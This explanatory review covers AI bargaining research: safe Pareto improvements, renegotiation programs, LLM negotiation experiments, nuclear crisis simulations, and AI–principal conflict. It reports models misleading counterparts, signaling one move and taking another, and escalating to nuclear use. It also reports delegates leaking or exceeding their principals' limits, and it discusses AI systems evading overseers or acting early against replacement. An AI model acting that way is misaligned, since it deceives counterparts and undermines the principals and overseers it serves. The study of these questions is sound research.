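Players might commit to burn some of their own winnings, which can produce the payoffs that a safe Pareto improvement requires. In one game, an improvement has to raise player 1's payoffs without changing player 2's. An outcome worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 has to become worth 5 and 0. No combination of actions produces this, but one pair of actions gives both players 5, so they play that pair and player 2 burns 5. In two-player games that have no safe Pareto improvement without burning, this method can help only one of the players.

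Payments between players, as in Chicken with Concede, are much more powerful and can create an improvement even in games without any dominated actions. Suppose nobody can concede and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for winning. The highest total payoff is now 7. The players can use payments to change each of player 1's payoffs from *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2 while leaving player 2's unchanged. Player 1 then loses only 6 in a crash and never does worse than before. Player 2 gains nothing, so has no strong reason to sign.

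If winning is worth 5 to both players and nobody can concede, payments don't help. Every outcome except the crash already produces a total of 6, which is the maximum, so there is nothing to add to those outcomes, and improving only the crash would encourage daring. The players can still gain by selling a bet to an outsider:

1. They commit to swerve in the real game, which gives them 3 each, whatever they write on the papers.
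2. They commit to payments that give each of them what the original game would have given. If player 1 wrote "dare" and player 2 wrote "swerve", player 2 pays 2, which leaves them with 5 and 1.
3. If both wrote "dare", each pays 12 to whoever holds the bet, which leaves them with −9 each.
4. Before writing anything, they sell the bet and split the price.

The bet pays 24 if both players write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, both do so with probability 1/36, so the bet is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Each player then gains 0.33 if the buyer pays full value, and nobody ever crashes. The arrangement is insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum in advance and would have to pay out if they crashed. Only the buyer has to estimate the chance of a crash.

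This method works only if the players don't bind themselves to daring before the sale to drive up the price. They also mustn't learn anything about each other from the price, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding it until after play. Finally, the buyer must have no influence over the players. That would be hard to guarantee in a dispute between states, because a buyer who would earn a large sum if talks failed has a reason to make them fail. All the payment methods also assume that players can transfer value without loss and never run out of money.

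### A test on random games

To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They compared token games with two alternatives. In one, the players agree on a fixed outcome that is at least as good for both as anything that might otherwise happen. In the other, from the 2022 paper, the players give their delegates new goals and a limited set of actions.

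The results below combine all sizes. The last column covers only the games in which both players could gain. It shows how often the two players' favourite improvements differed, assuming every outcome of the original game was equally likely.

| Method | Some improvement exists | Both players can gain | Favourites differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed outcome** | 7.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| **Fixed outcome with payments** | 10.1% | 10.1% | 53% |
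| **New goals for delegates** | 6.4% | 6.4% | 3% |
| **New goals with payments** | 12.1% | 12.1% | 61% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 8.0% | 39% |
| **Token game with burning** | 10.6% | 8.0% | 39% |
| **Token game with payments** | 46.3% | 13.3% | 63% |

Most of the large apparent advantage that token games with payments have over every other method comes from improvements that help only one player. They make both players better off in 13.3% of games, compared with 12.1% for new goals with payments. But they raised the players' total payoff by an average of 0.15 across all games, about three times as much as any other method in the table.

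Stronger assumptions about which actions players will avoid made improvements more common. When the researchers also removed actions strictly dominated by a random mixture of other actions, the share of games with an improvement rose to 51.6% for token games with payments and 13.5% for plain token games.

Random payoffs are a poor model of real disputes, so these percentages don't measure how often states or companies could use the methods. A war is usually much worse for both sides than any peaceful outcome, whereas the worst outcome in a random game is often only slightly worse than the second worst. The percentages are more useful for comparing the methods with each other.

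### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues take a different approach, using programs that can read each other. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining strategy, which they call its default, and does the following:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
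3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out that improvement. Otherwise, follow the default.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, A and B negotiate over the values of a future superintelligent system. By default, A demands 50% of the influence whatever happens, while B demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. If both use renegotiation programs, they still demand 50% and 80%, but when the demands clash, each proposes that they try to take over by force without using the device. The proposals match, so they fight a less destructive war.

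With illustrative payoffs, where complete control is worth 100:

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both accept an even split** | 50 | 50 |
| **A gives in to B's demand** | 20 | 80 |
| **They fight without the device** | 15 | 25 |
| **B sets off the device** | −200 | −200 |

Renegotiation saves A 215 and B 225, although they still disagree about who deserves what. If B's program didn't renegotiate, A's would follow its default, so A would be no worse off for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side therefore expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, as long as it is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

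### A floor under the worst outcomes

The two programs might propose different improvements, and then they fall back on the doomsday device. To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the clash. If the sets overlap, a rule chosen in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each set can depend on how the other program chooses its set, so a program can limit its offer of a modest fallback to cases where it wouldn't otherwise have got something better.

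Their main theorem is that each side then has no reason to leave out a certain minimum. They illustrate it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Slot 3 gives each principal the same 1 it would get if its assistant accepted the other's favourite slot.

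An assistant can therefore accept slot 3 as a fallback without rewarding the other assistant's stubbornness, because the other gains no more from slot 3 than from conceding. If both reason this way, their sets overlap and each principal gets at least 1. This also answers the earlier objection to Yudkowsky's procedure, that softening a conflict might tempt the other side to demand more.

In general, the theorem guarantees each side the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the *Pareto meet minimum*. No side ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the doomsday example, a side that concedes completely gets 0 and the other side gets everything. The guarantee therefore raises a payoff of −200 to at least 0, but it doesn't promise the 15 and 25 that the parties got from matching proposals. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the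 guarantee can't be stronger, because the sides can hold beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

This is a low floor, but it would rule out wars that both sides consider worse than complete surrender. A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have been one. A war that leaves each side a reasonable hope of winning something could still happen.

The proof has a gap, which DiGiovanni's agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing. The programs offer the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively it renegotiates, so such a counterpart has little to lose by holding out for more. Offering the fallback only to counterparts that don't respond to it by renegotiating harder seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni had not yet formally confirmed that the repaired proof works.

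The theorem also assumes that the sides know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and can check how the other's program would have responded to a different program. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the central argument holds without independent choices, but adds that the incentives could change if one side can announce its commitment first.

### Whether each side would agree

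Even if an agreement would leave everyone better off when their strategies stay the same, it can change which strategies they choose. Suppose B is deciding whether to ask for 50 or 80, and thinks A would give in to a demand for 80 with probability 0.7. Without an agreement to renegotiate, asking for 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 200 = −4, so B asks for an even split. With the agreement, a clash leads only to a war without the device. Asking for 80 is then worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 25 = 63.5, so B asks for 80. A gets 20 if it gives in and 15 if it doesn't, instead of the 50 it would have got without the agreement.

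A would therefore want some assurance before it took part. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two conditions that B's demands might have to meet:

- **Participation independence** means that B demands what it would have demanded if A hadn't taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that B demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that A wouldn't take part.

Suppose B writes a program that demands 80 from everyone, whether or not they renegotiate. The program satisfies participation independence, because A can't lower the demand by staying out. But B chose 80 only because it expected A to renegotiate, so the program violates foreknowledge independence. If A doesn't renegotiate and refuses the demand, B sets off the device, which wouldn't have happened if B had planned for a counterpart that doesn't renegotiate.

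Participation independence is simpler to justify. If B's demand is the same whether or not A takes part, taking part doesn't worsen A's bargaining position. DiGiovanni thinks the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The example suggests it could matter because participation independence protects A when it decides whether to join, but by then B may already have become more aggressive in anticipation. Foreknowledge independence is also harder to check, since A would need to know how B would have planned for a different future.

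A side might also worry that counterparts who stay out of the agreement will bargain harder against those that join. The theorem assumes this won't happen, because if A offers a fallback only to those who don't bargain harder, bargaining harder forfeits it. DiGiovanni points out that this reasoning assumes each side responds to detailed information about the other. A cautious agent might deliberately look only at something crude, such as whether its counterpart uses these agreements at all, and treat their use as a sign of softness.

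Sides that all want an improvement may still prefer different ones, which recreates the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. In the random games, payments made such disagreements more common because players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. Offering sets of outcomes solves part of the problem, since both sides can at least agree on the minimum. They must also use the same rule for picking from the overlap between their sets, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of rule doesn't create a conflict of interest. A side that dislikes the rule can get the same results as under another rule by changing the set it offers, so the sides only have to coordinate on one, as they would on a programming language.

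Oesterheld has raised another problem, which DiGiovanni calls the "justification gap". Showing that *f*(*p*) is better than *p* gives a player no reason to prefer *f*(*p*) to some third option. The proof for Chicken with Concede shows only that the token game is better for both players than the original game, played as they would normally play it. A player who can make binding commitments might instead skip the token game, commit to daring and hope to get 5.

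Renegotiation programs are meant to close this gap because they can take any strategy as their default. The player who wants to commit to daring can put that commitment inside a renegotiation program, keep the same chance of winning 5, and do better if the other player has made the same commitment. But this answer depends on the theorem's assumptions about what each side believes.

### Decisions that could rule these agreements out

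DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Early systems or their developers could make such agreements impossible without realising it. DiGiovanni calls this *lock-out* and distinguishes two forms.

*Incentive lock-out* occurs when the parties could still carry out an agreement but at least one no longer wants to. Adding a surrogate goal only after settling a system's demands could cause this, for the reasons given in the previous section. Waiting too long could also cause it, if agreements are harder to reach once one side has committed.

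In *implementation lock-out*, a system can't carry out an agreement. For example, a developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add little risk. That may be too optimistic, because a misaligned system could cut itself off from its overseers and describe some other change of values as a surrogate goal. A developer would therefore need to define the exception narrowly.

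DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes to test current models for signs of these problems. The tests would look for models that:

- recommend commitments that could block a later agreement, including when a user asks for them
- fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help
- misunderstand the definition or make plain errors about other parties' incentives
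- treat disputed questions in the theory as settled
- make a high-stakes commitment without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so

The work would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that hand tasks to other agents, and finally to more realistic simulations. Researchers would also test simple remedies, such as giving a model reading material on the subject. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a more detailed plan, including what should count as an unambiguous failure.

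The focus is on clear failures because correcting them is less likely to have large unwanted effects than training a model to bargain differently in general. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones.

The center also wants AI systems to take over some of the theoretical research. When DiGiovanni wrote the agenda, models were mostly poor at reasoning about these agreements, even with a lot of background material. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this may no longer be true. The center is building a benchmark to track which research tasks models can do reliably, and plans to keep it internal by default because training on it could also advance general reasoning abilities. A model that scores well on the benchmark and can define a safe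 Pareto improvement may still make a rash commitment under pressure in a negotiation.

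## How current AI systems behave in negotiations and simulated crises

The experiments in earlier sections mostly tested particular remedies, such as readable programs and surrogate goals. Other researchers put language models on opposite sides of a business deal or an international crisis and record what they do. In simple trades, the models nearly always reach an agreement. In the most detailed crisis study, they often used nuclear weapons and never offered a concession. The rules of the games may explain much of this difference.

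### How often deals fail

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The models agreed 98.9% of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the value that the best possible contracts would have created. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Because deals in this game lost value with each round, between 21% and 34% of the available value was lost to delay. Liang and Xu treat this shrinkage as a stress test, not as an estimate of real-world losses from delay. Such losses would matter most in disputes where waiting is very harmful, such as a strike or a military standoff.

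Deals failed far more often in an experiment reported in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a different group and had to get as many points as possible for it. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three had to approve it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so the groups got their no-deal points, though the requested plan would have given all three more.

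In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would have helped everyone. The proposer put such a plan to a vote only six times, although a random choice would have selected one half the time. The number rose to 31 when the proposer was also shown how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could already have worked out from the payoffs it saw. The failures therefore seem to come from poor reasoning about what others will accept, a cause that theories of rational bargaining leave out. Stronger models may not make this mistake.

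Giving stronger models more information can also make them miss deals. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one of their games, three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only their own valuations and how the others ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact valuations. For Grok 4.7, the figure fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

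Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. A seller who knows the buyer's value might ask for 70, while a buyer who knows the seller's cost might offer 50, so they don't trade. Copies of the same model made incompatible demands like these when neither had private information. The problem also appeared between models from different developers. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, and in the auctions every pairing did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

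### What models do with information about the other side

In a second game, one buyer and one seller exchanged offers for a single item. In four-message negotiations, telling GPT-5.1 the other side's exact valuation, instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, raised its rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%. But the agreements became much more lopsided, with the average fairness score falling from the equivalent of a 70–30 split to about 94–6. In six-message negotiations, the same information raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, and its deals became similarly one-sided. However, seven of the ten models did better with the exact valuation in six-message negotiations when the score counted both agreement and fairness.

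GPT-5.1 also used the deadline. In a six-message negotiation, the fifth message is the last that can contain an offer, because the sixth can only accept or reject. GPT-5.1 made an offer at this point in 56.7% of negotiations with full information, compared with 16.7% when it knew only that a deal was possible. In about three quarters of these full-information offers, it demanded more than it had in its previous offer.

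Some of the models' messages were misleading. In a trade involving two kinds of goods, GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced", although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other side objected, and they reached a more even deal. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but Gemini challenged this and got the best possible trade. These individual examples don't show how often models deceive each other or how often the deception works.

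Earlier in the year, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models described a counterpart's preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals as a result. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than what the parties valued. The two experiments used different games, so it is unclear whether newer models have become better at exploiting what they know about a counterpart.

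Exact information was safer with a mediator than with the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues gave it to another copy of the same model, told it to propose the trade with the highest total gain, and let both sides accept or refuse. The results were close to the best possible. When the two sides negotiated directly over the same goods, all four models in this test did better knowing only each other's rankings than knowing the exact information. This supports the earlier proposals for sealed hardware, which would let a system use private facts to find a deal without revealing them to the other side.

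### What a weaker delegate costs its principal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The employees explained what they wanted to buy and sell, then had no further say. In the version where goods actually changed hands, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran versions in which Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated for some employees and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 negotiated for others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

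The employees didn't seem to notice the difference between deals by Opus and deals by Haiku, which they rated 4.05 and 4.06 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. The traders were colleagues with $100 each to spend, and every model came from the same developer, so competition between companies could look quite different.

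In the supply negotiations that Liang and Xu studied, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A principal could prevent most of these losses with a simple program that checks each contract before the delegate signs.

When models from different developers negotiated, capability did not determine which got the larger share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept 27% of the gains when it sold to other developers' models, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini. Instructions mattered even more, with the level of patience the prompt assigned to each side explaining 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. A principal can therefore partly set a model's bargaining style through the prompt.

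A delegate can also weaken its principal's position by revealing too much. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal negotiators in 1,435 scenarios. Depending on the model, they told the other side their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and agreed to terms beyond that limit in 1% to 26%. The best model represented its principal faithfully 75% of the time, while a simple rule-based program did so 92% of the time. Many of these models could not keep a secret until they decided to share it, an ability that research on safe disclosure assumes delegates have.

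### A tournament of nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues began the research on language models in simulated crises by having five models act as rival states for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated unpredictably, and none later calmed the crisis.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had four steps:

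1. Each model assesses the situation, its rival and its own judgement.
2. It predicts what the rival will do.
3. It chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and a private action, which can be different.
4. Both actions take effect at once, and the side that escalated more generally gains territory.

The models chose from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Actions at the nuclear level, including threats, had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

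At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately, and GPT-5.2 reached that level twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which is the problem of noise described in the first section. An explanation might not have helped, since a state that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing.

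### Whether signals matched actions

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signals, it more often did less than it had announced, while Claude more often did more. Gemini erred in both directions about equally. Payne gives a breakdown by level of escalation only for Claude:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the signal | Milder than the signal | More severe than the signal |
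|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (below 200)** | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| **Middle (200–500)** | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| **High (above 500)** | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne sees this as a cunning strategy in which Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. The scoring may exaggerate the pattern. An action matches a signal if their scores are within 50 points, at least in the overall figures and presumably in these. Artillery exchanges and all-out conventional war are only 40 points apart, so a model could announce the first, start the second and still count as honest. Threatening a nuclear strike and carrying one out are 100 points apart, so a model that signaled the first and did the second would count as a mismatch. Sorting the turns by action may also exaggerate the pattern, because the most severe actions can rarely be milder than their signals.

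It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. According to Payne's description of the procedure, each side sees the other's signal only after the turn, together with what the other side did. A signal could then affect a model's reputation, but it couldn't mislead the rival about the current turn. The models' private notes are better evidence of deceptive intent, since in some notes the models discuss exploiting a rival's mistaken beliefs.

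### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point whoever held more territory would win. Either kind of game could end sooner if one side gained enough territory, and half of the games with deadlines finished well before them. The results, without the games in which a model played itself, were:

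| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won immediately.

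Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. A simpler explanation is that escalating on the last turn is safe because the rival can't retaliate afterward. The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines. One prompt with a deadline warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Either way, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

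### Threats, credibility and concessions

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes rivals that carried on as before. It would also help to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model's threats. Claude followed through more often, but rivals de-escalated after its threats only slightly more often, 29% of the time.

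Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, based on the three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude, which rivals generally considered credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which rivals also considered credible, played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. The three pairs also played different scenarios. The games show that credible rivals can escalate quickly, but not that credibility was the cause. What rivals believed a model would do may matter more than how credible they found it, since GPT-5.2 had earned a reputation for restraint and its rivals took advantage of it.

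Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did in about 7% of their choices. Models sometimes became less violent when they were losing.

### Whether the models or the rules caused the escalation

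A costly conflict requires an alternative that both sides would prefer, and Payne's scoring offered hardly any. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so a concession only moved a player closer to defeat. A side could win the game by launching an all-out nuclear attack, and the result counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn. The prompts also discouraged backing down by warning that it would look weak and lose the state its allies. In the trading experiments, by contrast, failing to agree left both sides with nothing, and models nearly always reached a deal when they had time to exchange offers.

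In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models lead two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after the researchers gave one side new battlefield nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

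League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the format of the moves from Payne's study. They say they can't tell which change mattered, or rule out the rival explanation that models learn to escalate from Cold War writing on strategy. If goals are the cause, the result is only partly reassuring, because a principal who sends a delegate into a dispute will usually tell it to win on favourable terms.

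*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Payne's study ran 21 games, all in English, with only a few for each combination of models and scenario and no human players for comparison. Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

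These experiments show what particular models tend to do under particular instructions, not what the same models would do if they controlled real weapons, answered to human commanders, or believed the crisis was real. Project Deal comes closest to real stakes, but it involved items of little value, such as ping-pong balls and a used bicycle.

Several of these studies also used models that are now out of date. Developers have replaced all three of Payne's models, as well as the Claude models in Project Deal, the GPT-5.2 in Liang and Xu's negotiations and the Qwen model in Ali's votes. The experiment by Erdogan and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models may be better at finding deals, but the auction results give no reason to expect that they will always demand less.

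League and Dawson propose to find the source of the escalation by simulating the same crisis a few hundred times with the same model. They would give the model a goal in some runs and let it choose its own in others. Under each condition, it would pick from a list of moves in some runs and write its own moves in the rest. The experiment would be cheap compared with most AI research, and researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models.

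## Conflict between an AI system and the people it acts for

The models in the crisis simulations had no principal to consult. A real delegate usually would have one, but could still come into conflict with it in two ways. The delegate might try to serve its principal but start a fight that the principal would never have approved. Or it might have its own aims and end up bargaining or fighting with the people it is supposed to act for.

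### Fights that the principal would not have approved

Clifton and colleagues call a conflict *unendorsed* if it results from decisions that the principal would have rejected after careful thought at the time of deployment. The timing matters because a system can change its principal's mind. If months of one-sided advice from the system persuade a principal to approve an attack they would have rejected at deployment, the conflict is still unendorsed, even if the system did not intend to manipulate anyone.

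The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) gives two conditions that must both hold before a loyal system enters such a conflict:

1. The system lacks an ability it needs to avoid the conflict, or it misunderstands what its principal wants. For example, it might underestimate how bad the principal would consider a war.
2. Consulting the principal doesn't prevent the mistake.

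A loyal system should ask its principal before it does anything irreversible, but this safeguard can fail. The system may already have locked itself into a design that prevents it from making credible promises or disclosing secrets safely. Its advice may have distorted the principal's judgement, or a catastrophe may have left nobody to ask. Commitment races also make consultation risky, because if the system waits even a day for approval, a rival may bind itself to a demand first.

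*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (x-risk means existential risk) argues that loyal systems will act on their principals' conflicting wishes too quickly for people to settle the disputes. But speed is partly a design choice. A developer could require human approval for threats and binding demands while letting the system handle everything else. The system would then be at a disadvantage against rivals that don't wait for approval, so developers in a race may be unwilling to add this requirement unless others do too.

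Clifton and colleagues propose a manual that would tell overseers how to train loyal systems to avoid these failures. They also think some precautions could help if a system turns out to be disloyal. Even without knowing exactly what goals systems will acquire, a developer can predict that the competitive training described earlier may make them spiteful, and can avoid that training. But the developer has to act before the systems start behaving well only to get through training.

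### Failures of control and of cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a mathematical account of how loyal and disloyal delegates can let their principals down. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road, and both routes become congested if the cars choose the same one:

| | Autobahn | Beachfront |
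|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. This is a failure of *cooperation*, because they would average 4 if they took turns having the autobahn to themselves. A failure of *control* occurs when a car takes the autobahn although its passenger would prefer the scenic road.

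Both kinds of failure can come from what the delegates want or from what they are able to do. Sourbut and colleagues therefore use four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely a delegate's preferences match its principal's | How close a delegate comes to its best response to the others |
| **Cooperation** | How closely the delegates' preferences match one another's | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the delegates close |

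The cars average 3 in their worst equilibrium and 4 in their best outcome, so cars that average 3.5 score 0.5 for their capability to cooperate.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the highest possible average. The limit is the sum of the losses from disloyalty, individual mistakes and failure to cooperate, plus a correction for delegates that weigh the principals' stakes differently than the principals do. If the cars make no mistakes and have exactly their passengers' preferences, only the loss from failure to cooperate remains, which is (1 − 0.5) × (4 − 3) = 0.5 per passenger.

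The correction matters because even perfectly loyal and capable delegates may not produce the highest total gain for their principals. Suppose one deal is worth 4 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and another is worth 2 and 4. The second deal has the higher total, 6 instead of 5. But if the first delegate measures its principal's gains on a scale twice as large, the delegates calculate totals of 9 and 8 and choose the first deal. That deal is still efficient, since no other deal is better for both principals, but it favours the first principal.

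Sourbut and colleagues also prove that even with perfect control, the outcome can be almost as bad as the worst possible. This supports the earlier claim that loyalty alone does not prevent conflict. However, the principals in their model cannot act after delegating, so the model leaves out consultation, which Clifton and colleagues treat as a possible safeguard.

### Whether people and AI systems would go to war

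A system whose aims differ from its principal's could still make a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that war between AI and humanity would be more likely than war between states. The argument covers AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with people. A single system, a swarm of copies or a group of AI-run companies could fight a civil war without having a government.

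Goldstein's first reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought a war against AI systems before, and a biological weapon that kills people wouldn't damage a computer. People may also be overconfident because they find it hard to see AI systems as anything but tools.

Uncertainty prevents a deal only if it makes both sides too optimistic, and the more a war would destroy, the more optimistic they must be to prefer it to a deal. Suppose the sides dispute 100 and war would destroy 20. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 48 from war, so an even split is better for both. If each puts its chance at 65%, each expects 52 and no split satisfies both. But if war would destroy half the prize, even two sides that were certain of victory would expect only 50 each, so neither would gain by fighting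 instead of splitting evenly. Disagreement about the odds is therefore most dangerous when both sides expect war to destroy little. Developers can also run, copy and test their own systems, so they have far more access to them than states have to a rival's army. How much they learn from this access depends on whether the systems show their full abilities in tests.

Power shifts are a stronger reason. AI capabilities grow quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, and could grow faster still if the systems improve themselves. This creates the motive for preventive war described earlier. Some compromises would also shift power. A system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, which would give a military advantage to whichever side held them.

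People can slow an AI rival's growth without a war by not building the next system, an option that declining states usually lack. Competition between developers makes this hard. The comparison with declining states also assumes that today's system will benefit from the power of later systems. If its developer plans to replace it with a system that has different aims, today's system is the declining side and has its own reason to act early.

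Goldstein's last reason is that people and AI systems would struggle to keep a war limited. States often limit wars by observing obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it.

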